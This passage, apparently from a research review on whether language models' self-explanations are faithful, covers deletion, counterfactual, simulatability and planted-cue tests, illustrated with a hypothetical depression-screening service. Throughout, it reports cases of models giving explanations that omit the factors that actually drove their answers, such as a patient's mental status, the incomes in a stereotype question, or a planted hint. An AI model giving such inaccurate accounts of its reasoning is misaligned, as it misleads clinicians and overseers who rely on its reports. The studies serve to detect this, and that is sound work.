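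The food recalls also revealed a weakness in counting label changes. Gemma 2B labelled every fully masked title "biological", so full masking did not change the label of the 30% of titles it had already labelled "biological". Llama 3, by contrast, output a message that the text was missing in 83% of cases. A screening model that defaults to "no referral" on an empty transcript would have the same problem as Gemma 2B, since masking might never change its negative predictions.

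Counterfactuals were unreliable on this task. They changed the label for only 11% of recalls with Gemma 2B, 41% with Gemma 7B and 29% with Llama 3, while those from the two larger models changed it for about 95% of film reviews. The models often found the right word but made an edit that didn't change the label. For example, the Gemma models put "salmonella" in bold, and Llama 3 replaced it with "E. coli", which is also a biological hazard.

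The 2025 study covered models of up to 70 billion parameters and a third task, and again found that self-explanations were plausible but not fully faithful. For counterfactuals, Randl and colleagues propose generating several candidates at random and keeping one that changes the label. If each attempt had an independent 29% chance of changing the label, at least one of nine attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. In their experiments, this approach was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a Shapley method. Checking the label guarantees that the chosen edit changes the prediction, but a sweeping rewrite like the Ned Kelly review would also pass.

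### Explaining in another language

*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether the language of a model's explanation affects the highlights that come with it. This question might arise for a screening service that reads interviews in Hindi and reports to its staff in English. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, whether a text supported a claim and whether a post was hateful. Each model returned a label, highlights copied from the text and a short explanation, either in the language of the text or in English. Changing the language of the explanation altered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

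Banerjee and colleagues counted labels instead of measuring probabilities. Their comprehensiveness is the share of labels that change when they mask the highlights. Their sufficiency is the share that stay the same when the model sees only the highlights, so here a higher number means that the highlights are enough. Asking for English lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24 combinations of language, task and model, though some of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The largest relative fall came when Qwen checked claims in Hindi:

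| Language of the explanation | Labels changed by masking the highlights | Labels kept with only the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 57.9% | 33.4% |
| English | 10.1% | 61.2% |

In one example, a Hindi text described a woman who took an umbrella because it was raining. When Qwen explained its answer in Hindi, it highlighted both the rain and the umbrella, and masking the two phrases changed its answer. When it explained in English, it highlighted only the rain, and masking that phrase did not change the answer. Qwen wrote the highlights before the explanation, but the request for English was already in the prompt, so it still affected them.

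The highlights that came with English explanations often matched people's highlights better. For Qwen on pairs of Bengali sentences, the overlap rose from 0.375 to 0.507 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the highlights became more plausible but less faithful. On hateful posts, the overlap often fell as well. In one Chinese example, Llama's highlights left out the slur when the model had to write its explanation in English.

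The scores may instead reflect how easily the labels change when any words are masked. Good highlights should score high on both measures, so the two shares should add up to well over 1, but in most of these tests they add up to between 0.8 and 1. A model that changes its answer whenever words are missing gets high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, whatever it highlights, and a model that rarely changes its answer gets the reverse. Asking for English may therefore have made the labels less sensitive to missing words instead of making the highlights less faithful. The main results don't include random masking, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

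A service that changes the language of its reports should repeat its tests, because the same model may then highlight different phrases in the same interview.

### Forecasting clinical trials

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, November 2026) included a random control. DeepSeek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, neither among the strongest models of late 2026, read the registered plans of clinical trials. On one task they estimated the probability that a trial would end early, and on the other they estimated how many participants it would enrol. Each task used 250 plans. With each prediction, the model listed up to five pieces of evidence, each with a word-for-word quotation.

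Shen deleted the passages that contained the quotations, resubmitted the plan and measured how far the prediction moved in either direction. Shen repeated this with an equal number of random passages of similar length. For comparison, Shen also ran the test on a much simpler predictor, the concept probe.

| Task | Predictor | Change without the cited passages | Change without random passages | Ratio | Predictions that stayed the same |
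|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.152 | 0.110 | 1.4 | 37% |
| Completion | GPT-5.6-terra | 0.109 | 0.091 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Completion | Concept probe | 0.133 | 0.051 | 2.6 | 0% |
| Sample size | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.512 | 0.282 | 1.8 | 9% |
| Sample size | GPT-5.6-terra | 0.442 | 0.244 | 1.8 | 25% |
| Sample size | Concept probe | 0.346 | 0.187 | 1.9 | 0% |

On the first task, deleting the evidence DeepSeek cited moved its probability by 15 percentage points on average, not much more than the 11 points from random deletions. Changes on the second task are in the natural logarithm of the estimate, so a change of 0.512 means that the estimate rose or fell by a factor of about 1.7, and 0.282 means a factor of about 1.3.

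#### How much the quoted evidence mattered

On trial completion, deleting the passages the models cited as evidence had only slightly more effect than deleting random passages. The ratio of the two effects was 1.2 for GPT-5.6-terra and 1.4 for DeepSeek. Even these ratios may be too high, because the random passages were on average only 80 to 89% as long as the cited ones, so deleting the cited passages removed roughly 12 to 25% more text. If the effect of a deletion grows in proportion to its length, this difference could explain all of GPT-5.6-terra's ratio but only part of DeepSeek's.

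Other problems push the ratios down. If a model's answers vary from run to run, the variation adds to both columns and brings the ratio closer to 1. Rounding also hides small effects. DeepSeek used only 14 different probabilities, all multiples of 5%, so a shift from 62% to 60% could have disappeared. This may partly explain why it returned exactly the same probability for 37% of the plans after its cited passages were deleted. In 34% of the plans, deleting the cited passages and deleting the random ones gave identical results. Where the results differed, the cited passages had the larger effect in 61% of cases for DeepSeek and 57% for GPT-5.6-terra.

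The direction of the changes is better evidence that the quotations mattered. If a model cites a passage as a reason to expect early termination, deleting the passage should lower the model's predicted probability of early termination. Among the predictions on trial completion that changed, about 73% of DeepSeek's and 74% of GPT-5.6-terra's moved in the expected direction. Changes in a random direction would give about 50%.

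Tests that kept only the cited passages gave similar results. On trial completion, DeepSeek's prediction moved by 0.226 when it saw only the cited passages and by 0.275 when it saw only random ones. The difference was much larger on sample size, where the prediction moved by 0.345 with the cited passages and 0.673 with random ones. GPT-5.6-terra's results were close to DeepSeek's on both tasks.

The models' evidence was clearly more faithful for sample size than for trial completion, probably because trial plans contain direct clues to sample size. A title may identify the trial as a pilot or feasibility study, and some plans include the statistical assumptions behind the planned number of participants. Whether a trial will finish depends on things like money and recruitment, and the plan may contain little information about them. The models predicted completion poorly. Their balanced accuracy,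 which averages the accuracy on completed and terminated trials, was 61% for DeepSeek and 63% for GPT-5.6-terra, where guessing gives 50%. A weak prediction may come from a general impression of the plan that no five passages could convey. Depression screening could resemble either task, depending on whether the speaker names the symptoms or only hints at them.

On the two tasks, Shen couldn't find 16 to 19% of the quotations in the plans, even after allowing for small differences in wording. The deletion test doesn't cover these quotations because there was nothing to delete, so a screening service would also need to run a text search.

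#### How the concept probe works

The concept probe makes its predictions by adding up a list of weights, so its true reasons are known. Shen built it in four steps:

1. A small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reads the plan. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, records which of 65,536 features become active.
2. A language model looks at passages where a feature is active and gives it a name, such as "specific tumor stage or grade criteria".
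3. A second language model sees only the name and has to pick out other passages where the feature is active. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 passed this check. Shen calls these features concepts.
4. A statistical method learns from 6,000 past trials how strongly each concept goes with early termination. For trial completion, 162 concepts received a weight.

The probe turns the concepts in a new plan into a prediction with the formula

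$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = b + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

Here $P$ is the probability of early termination, $z_j$ is 1 if concept $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is the weight of concept $j$, and $b$ is a constant. Each concept that is present therefore multiplies the odds of early termination by $e^{w_j}$. The explanation lists the five concepts with the largest weights, combines all the others into one factor, and quotes the passage where each listed concept is most active.

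For a study of rectal cancer, the five factors were 1.25, 1.25, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78, and the other 30 concepts together contributed a factor of 1.92. The explanation is exact because the model calculates the odds of early termination by multiplying these factors. Their product was 1.06 and the constant was zero, so the odds were 1.06 to 1, a probability of 0.52.

The passages quoted beside the concepts are less convincing. In the cancer study, the concept "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" came with the quotation "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity". On trial completion, 84% of the concept names shared no meaningful word with the passage quoted for them. The five listed concepts also carried only 38% of the total weight on average. The probe's explanations are faithful and fully grounded, but a doctor might find them baffling. They also explain only the probe's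 own prediction, not DeepSeek's or GPT-5.6-terra's.

The comparison still shows that the test can detect faithful evidence when a predictor is built to depend on it. The probe's 2.6 may be too low, because 42% of its cited concepts on trial completion were also active elsewhere in the plan and so could survive the deletion. On sample size, however, the probe did no better than the language models when Shen deleted the cited passages, and worse when Shen kept only those passages.

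Shen also gave DeepSeek the probe's concepts, along with notes on how each had related to past trial outcomes. DeepSeek's balanced accuracy on trial completion rose from 61% to 71%. When Shen reversed every note, so that signs of termination appeared as signs of completion, accuracy fell 18 points below its level without notes. DeepSeek clearly used this evidence. Such use is easier to establish when the researcher controls the evidence than when the model selects its own.

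### Medical exam questions

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (September 2026), Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi reached a harsher conclusion about medical explanations. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, each describing a patient and offering five answers. The models wrote their reasoning, the key clinical concepts behind their answer, the answer and their confidence in it. The researchers then removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as causal.

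Of the cited concepts, 23.3% passed, or 25% when the six models' scores are averaged. Correct answers scored lower on average than wrong ones (0.212 compared with 0.398). Bolla and colleagues call this a correctness paradox and suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts, then justify them with plausible medical language.

#### Concepts that overlap or were never in the text

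Removing one concept at a time misses redundant evidence, a limitation stated in the paper. Exam questions often give several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so removing all the cited concepts together would be a better test of whether the model ignored them.

Other cited concepts are conclusions that the model drew from the question and not part of its text. The paper's own example shows the problem. The question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and asks what further tests would probably find. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits a genetic disorder called DiGeorge syndrome. It cited five concepts:

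| Cited concept | Did the answer change when the researchers removed it? |
|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (the jaw and palate) | No |
| Cardiac anomalies | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Yes |

This gives a score of 3 out of 5. But the paper's summary of the case mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome, the diagnosis GPT-4o-mini inferred, nor hypoparathyroidism, another name for the answer it chose (a lack of parathyroid hormone). The paper doesn't explain what the researchers removed for these two concepts. If they removed nothing, the answer changed by chance, and if they removed the answer option, the change was to be expected. Inferred concepts can also make the score too low, since removing nothing will usually leave the answer unchanged.

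#### Answers that change under any edit

The paper has no random-deletion control, but two of its other experiments offer a rough substitute. In one, the researchers asked each question ten times without changing it. In the other, they used GPT-4o-mini to write three paraphrases of each question that were supposed to keep every clinical detail.

| Model | Answers changed by removing a cited concept | Answers changed by a paraphrase | Repeated runs that differed from the most common answer |
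|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (a 32-billion-parameter version) | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% | 9% |

For GLM, OpenBioLLM and MiniMax, a paraphrase changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had cited as a reason, so their scores give no evidence that the cited concepts mattered more than other parts of the question. For the other three models, removing a cited concept changed the answer about 1.6 to 2.4 times as often as a paraphrase, so those concepts probably had some influence. Paraphrases are an imperfect control because they alter the whole text and may lose details. Deleting other findings from the same question would be a better control.

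Unstable answers could also explain the correctness paradox. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. Asking it the same question again will change its answer half the time. If it cites five irrelevant concepts and the researchers remove them one by one, the score will average 0.5, which makes the explanation look unusually faithful. A model that gives the same answer every time because six findings all support it may score zero. Wrong answers are more likely to be unstable, so they would score higher even if their explanations were equally good.

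The paper's results fit this account. Answers that were less consistent over the ten runs had higher scores (correlation −0.466). The questions MedGemma answered least consistently had an average score of 0.90, while those MiniMax answered most consistently scored 0.043. Scores were also higher on questions that more of the models got wrong. Bolla and colleagues take the link with consistency as a sign that a model that always gives the same answer may have a stable shortcut. That could be true of some questions, but the experiment can't distinguish such a shortcut from strong and redundant evidence.

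The researchers don't give the temperature, which controls how random the output is, for the runs where they removed concepts. They used 0.7 for the ten repeated runs, a setting that makes the output vary. If they turned the randomness off for the removals, repeating the same question would give the same answer, but unstable answers would probably still change under small edits, as they did under paraphrases.

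Bolla and colleagues also report that different models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. They warn that models can reach the same answer through different reasoning. However, the concepts cited by a single model overlapped by only 3 to 14% between runs. The concepts therefore varied about as much between models as between runs of one model, and some of this variation may be only in wording.

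The paper's warning about symptoms is the most relevant to mental health screening. Only 19.2% of the 156 cited symptoms changed the answer when removed, compared with 31.8% of 170 anatomical concepts, and the paper calls explanations based on symptoms the least trustworthy. Redundancy could also explain this result, and in a depression interview it could affect almost every highlight, since nearly all highlights would be symptoms.

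## Whether explanations help predict what the model does next

Deleting highlighted phrases leaves gaps in the text, and it can't test reasons that aren't phrases in the text. Researchers can avoid both problems by running the model again on a counterfactual, which is a complete text that is either an edited version of the original input or closely similar to it. A faithful explanation should also fit what the model does with the counterfactual.

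In the invented screening case, the explanation mentioned only the woman's symptoms. Anyone who believed it would expect the model to output "refer" again if the therapy question were removed from the interview. The model would instead output "no referral", so the explanation would fail the test.

### Inserting a word

The simplest edit to a model's input is to add a word. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, trained T5-base, a small language model, to classify short texts and explain its classifications. They searched for words that changed the prediction when inserted, then checked whether the new explanation included them. One text described a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the model judged that it neither supported nor contradicted "A tall person in a suit". When they changed "a suit" to "a blue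 suit", the prediction changed to "contradiction", but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't include the word "blue".

The search found such a failure in 37 to 59% of the texts for the worst-scoring set-up on each of three datasets. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. The search tried only a few words in a few places, and trying more would probably have found more failures.

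The test also has a loophole, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. A model that repeats the whole input as its explanation always mentions the inserted word, so it always passes. A useful explanation also has to leave out what didn't matter. Like label-only deletion tests, it also misses shifts in probability that leave the label unchanged. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure how far all the probabilities move:

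$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

Here $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the model's probabilities for label $y$ before and after the insertion. With two labels, if one label's probability rises from 1% to 49%, the shift is 0.48, even though the predicted label stays the same. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A score of 0 means that readers can't tell from the mentions which words mattered.

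The two tests can disagree, as these results for Llama 2 (70 billion parameters, answering before explaining) show:

| Task | Prediction-changing words missing from the explanation | Correlation between shift and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29% | 0.41 |
| Multiple-choice common-sense questions | 24% | 0.08 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense | 70% | 0.17 |

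The explanations for the multiple-choice questions looked the most faithful on the original test and the least faithful on the new one. They tended to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words affected the model's answer.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), Siegel, Heess and colleagues extended the work to 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They also found that short explanations tend to score higher on the correlation. Few insertions change the prediction (only 1.4% did for Qwen 2.5 72B when it had to spot the sentence that defies common sense), so a long explanation mostly adds mentions of words that had no effect. They therefore asked the models for explanations of several lengths and measured how well the mentions separated words that mattered from words that didn't. On this measure and the older ones, larger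 and more accurate models were more faithful. But on common-sense tasks, an accurate model's real reasons are probably the ones that people find plausible anyway, so the trend may not hold for a screening model that relies on the interviewer's questions.

In one example from Atanasova and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 72B was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. It gave a 99.8% probability that the text left open whether the man was outdoors. After the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave a 94% probability that he was outdoors, and its explanation was that sweeping the ground implied this. The researchers count the explanation as unfaithful because it omits "greyish". But the added word may have made the model give more weight to the sweeping, in which case the explanation correctly names the evidence the model used and omits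 only what made the model use it. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and still want explanations to mention the inserted word. That seems right for screening, because a clinician would want to know that an irrelevant adjective can overturn a referral.

### Changing a fact about the patient

Medical explanations usually cite findings, such as a patient's blood pressure or mood, instead of single adjectives. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore edited whole concepts. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and rewrote the question with one concept removed or, in some experiments, replaced. The researchers then sampled 50 answers to each version, which makes their results less vulnerable to random variation than the medical exam test by Bolla and colleagues. They estimated two quantities for each concept:

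- its effect, which is how far the distribution of answers moved after the edit (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changed)
- its mention rate, which is the share of explanations that imply the concept influenced the answer

The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between a concept's effect on the model's answer and how often the explanations mention it. The score is high when explanations mention influential concepts much more often than unimportant ones.

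On 30 medical exam questions, the average score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sample was too small to rank the models, with 90% intervals of 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude. All three models are much weaker than those of late 2026.

One question described a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused hospital meals. The models had to choose the best long-term treatment.

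| Concept | Effect on Claude | Claude's mention rate | Effect on GPT-4o | GPT-4o's mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental status (she was "alert and oriented"), although removing it affected the answers more than removing any other concept. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which affected the answers much less. GPT-4o's low score of 0.13 on this question is weaker evidence, because no single concept had much effect on its answer. Either the findings were redundant or the answer depended on something else. In both cases, the correlation compares mention rates with effects close to zero.

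A question about social stereotypes gave a clearer result. GPT-4o was asked which of two men helping with a bake sale, one rich and one low-income, was incompetent. It almost always declined to choose, explaining that what the men were doing was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, it often chose the man who was asking for help. The incomes had an effect of 0.64, but the explanations never mentioned them. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model decline when a question mentions a social group. A screening model could similarly react to, for example, any mention of suicide without its explanations revealing this.

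Editing one concept at a time can produce records of patients who could not exist. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, one edited breast cancer record described a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Editing one concept at a time also misses redundant evidence, as deleting one phrase at a time does.

### Guessing the answer to a similar case

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids impossible patients by comparing real cases. It tests simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's answers on related inputs. The test has four steps:

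1. A model receives a case, such as a description of a heart patient, gives a yes-or-no prediction and explains it.
2. The researchers choose a second case from the same dataset that differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first case, the prediction for it and the second case. It guesses what the first model will predict for the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
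4. The first model makes its prediction for the second case, which shows whether the guesses were right.

The researchers calculate the normalized simulatability gain from the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, its errors fall by a third, so the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. The same rise from 0.85 to 0.95 would give a gain of 0.67. A gain of 1 means the predictor makes no errors when it has the explanations, and a negative gain means they made its guesses less accurate.

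The test covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets concerned health (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer). The others concerned income, employees who quit, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The five predictors were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over them, every model's explanations helped:

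| Model that explained itself | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B (lowest gain) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest gain) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

Very small models did worse, but increasing size beyond a modest level had no clear benefit. Longer reasoning hardly helped either. For the Qwen3 models, the short explanations written for users helped the predictors more than the full chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

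The gain varied more between datasets than between most models, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. All the Gemma 3 models had negative gains on the moral dilemmas, including −30% for Gemma 3 12B.

A model can have a high gain even when its medical predictions are often wrong. Qwen3 32B had a gain of 35.6% across all the datasets but was right about only 52% of the heart disease cases. Its explanations helped predict its outputs, including its mistakes.

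### What the gain implies about self-knowledge

Part of the gain may depend little on the reasons given. When the first model gave the same answer to both cases, predictors wrongly expected a change 17 to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12 to 20% of the time with one. Any confident explanation might reduce these errors by making the original answer look firmer.

The researchers checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same case. They compared the top three models in each family:

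| Family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

An explanation from another model therefore provided about 88 to 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit came from information that any capable model would give when explaining the same answer to the same case. The remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points depended on the model explaining itself, a difference that was small but statistically significant in all five families.

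In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the short time in the job, while Claude's listed low pay, a junior post, age and education. In the second case, where the employee had more education and more years in the job, GPT-5.2 changed its answer to "no". All five predictors guessed this answer correctly when given GPT-5.2's own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

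*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes the difference to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about the model that an outside observer lacks. The reasoning models might have drawn on their private chains of thought, but the Gemma 3 models wrote none and still had a 1.7-point advantage.

There is a simpler explanation for the advantage. A model that associates a short time in the job with quitting may use this association in its prediction and repeat it in its explanation. The explanation would then contain information about that particular model, even if the model had no access to its own computation. Such associations would not lead a screening model to cite the interviewer's question about therapy.

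The comparison also doesn't prove that a model explains its own predictions better than any outside observer could. The other models explained their own answers without analyzing how the first model behaved. An observer who had studied thousands of the first model's predictions might write better explanations than the model itself.

### Why an average cannot vouch for one patient

Between 5 and 15% of the explanations were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

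The explanation may not have caused all of these errors, since the count includes cases the predictors would have gotten wrong without it. Some of the models also answer inconsistently, so no explanation could make their answers fully predictable. But inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall. A predictor that always picked Qwen3 32B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8%, but the measured gain was 35.6%.

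The gain is an average, so it can't show whether the explanation of one patient's referral is faithful. A service with a gain of 33% might still give a clinician a misleading explanation. The models' stated confidence is only a weak sign of whether an explanation is misleading. Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the model reported high confidence in its answer and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. To check one patient's explanation, the service would have to run variants of that patient's interview.

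The health cases were also much tidier than interviews. A template turned rows from medical tables into sentences, describing, for example, a male patient with "normal cholesterol, and normal blood pressure". Every feature was explicit and had a few fixed values. In an interview, the same trouble may come up in several answers or only in a hint, and it isn't obvious which two interviews differ in only one respect.

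The researchers also tried the test on hand-written questions about social stereotypes. Qwen3 32B's gain fell from 35.6% in the main test to 9.4%, and Gemma 3 27B's fell from 34.9% to 2.9%. Both the subject and the format had changed, so either could explain the drop. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that the gains from medical tables apply to transcripts.

### Other predictors and human readers

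*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that open-ended explanations from Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B did not improve the accuracy of five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After further training, the two Qwen models wrote explanations that helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that a difference in tasks may explain the contrast with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

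How much explanations help depends on the predictor. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points and Qwen3 32B's by 11.9, but Gemini guessed more answers correctly without explanations (79.4%) than Qwen did with them (76.9%). A strong predictor can often infer the answer from the cases themselves, a concern that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises in its subtitle, "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations". A small gain may therefore mean that the explanations were poor or that the predictor didn't need them.

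How much an explanation helps also depends on its form. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares models' own rationales with attribution results put into words. The predictor sees a question about a passage and the model's answer, then guesses the model's answer to a different question about the same passage. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that chains of thought helped substantially more than attributions in this kind of test. This doesn't show that the attributions are less faithful, because an accurate list of the words that decided one answer may reveal little about how the model will answer another question. Phrases highlighted without reasons have the same limitation.

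People seem to benefit less than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to guess GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. With GPT-4's explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With about 700 guesses in each condition, the two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance, so it hardly justifies the much larger rise in confidence.

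Language models acting as judges gained far more, about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The judges could apparently decline to guess, so some of this gain may come from answering more often. They agreed with the volunteers' guesses only about 60% of the time, so it is doubtful that they can substitute for human readers.

The volunteers' comments show that they predicted well when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, and badly when it offered a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used only language models as predictors, so its gains don't show that explanations would help clinicians predict a screening model's behaviour.

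### Asking the model what would change its answer

A clinician could also ask the model what would have to be different for it to output "no referral". The model then writes its own counterfactual, as in the test by Madsen and colleagues. A good counterfactual is valid, meaning the edit actually changes the prediction, and minimal, meaning no smaller edit would change it.

Suppose a model rates a man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as likely to have heart disease, and would change its answer only if his pressure were 128 or lower. If the model explains that it would have answered differently at 90, the explanation is valid but doesn't show how close he is to the threshold. Naming 133 instead would make the edit small, but the explanation would be false because the model would still give the same answer.

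In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to make one mistake or the other. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. The heart disease task described each patient only by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, which gave 1,936 possible patients. The researchers collected the model's prediction for every patient, so they knew the smallest edit that would change each prediction.

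When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, o3's edits always changed the prediction, but on the heart disease dataset they overshot the smallest successful edit by an average of half the range of the data. In 34% of cases, o3 chose the lowest or highest possible value of every feature. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of the edits were the smallest that would change the prediction.

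When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would change the prediction, the models often made edits that were too small. On the income data, the share of edits that changed the prediction fell from an average of 97% to 36%. The models found the smallest successful edit 14.9% of the time on average, and o3 found it for 17.5% of the heart patients.

These failures seem to occur because the models are unable to predict their own answers to the edited cases. Mayne and colleagues examined 30 chains of thought from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and found no attempt to predict its own answer. Telling the model to make this prediction raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures, since o3 made no mistakes when asked which of four cases was closest to a given one. Unstable predictions don't explain them either.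 When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its unsuccessful edits still failed under every wording.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own predictions would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also made more of their edits in the passages that people had marked as evidence.

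Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The two results are compatible. All the models Mayne and colleagues tested had at least 27 billion parameters, and the benefit of size may level off, as it did in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The tasks also differed. Film reviews are easy to reverse, and Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original text, not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

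Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model identify the key evidence for its prediction before making its edits. The edits became smaller and matched people's evidence better, but changed the prediction less often. They conclude that these edits reflected the structure of the prompt more than the model's reasons. This could affect screening services, because asking for the key symptoms first seems a natural way to get a clear explanation.

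Even a valid edit may not show why the model made its original prediction. In the invented case, the model might replace "worn out by noon" with "I have never felt better". Such a strong statement of health could change the prediction from "refer" to "no referral" even though the therapy question had caused the referral. To find the cause, the service would also have to remove the therapy question and leave the woman's answers unchanged.

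## Whether models admit the influence of planted cues

A screening service can test the effect of the therapy question only if someone suspects that it matters. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding an influence themselves, called a planted cue, and then checking whether the explanation mentions it. The cue might be a hint that points to a wrong answer.

### How the test works

Suppose a model reads an interview with a healthy man and outputs "no referral". A tester adds a line at the top, "The receptionist thinks this patient is depressed", and runs the model again. The model now outputs "refer" and explains that the man sounds tired. The added line changed the output, but the explanation doesn't mention it.

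The full test repeats this over many inputs:

1. Run the model on each input and record its answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a different answer and run the model again.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the one the cue pointed to.
4. Count how many of the explanations in these cases mention the cue.

If 30 of 100 answers change to the cued option when a cue is added, and 12 of the 30 explanations mention the cue, the acknowledgement rate is 40%. Some of those answers may have changed by chance. If 3 of 100 answers change to that option when the tester repeats the input without a cue, about 3 of the 30 explanations correctly omitted it.

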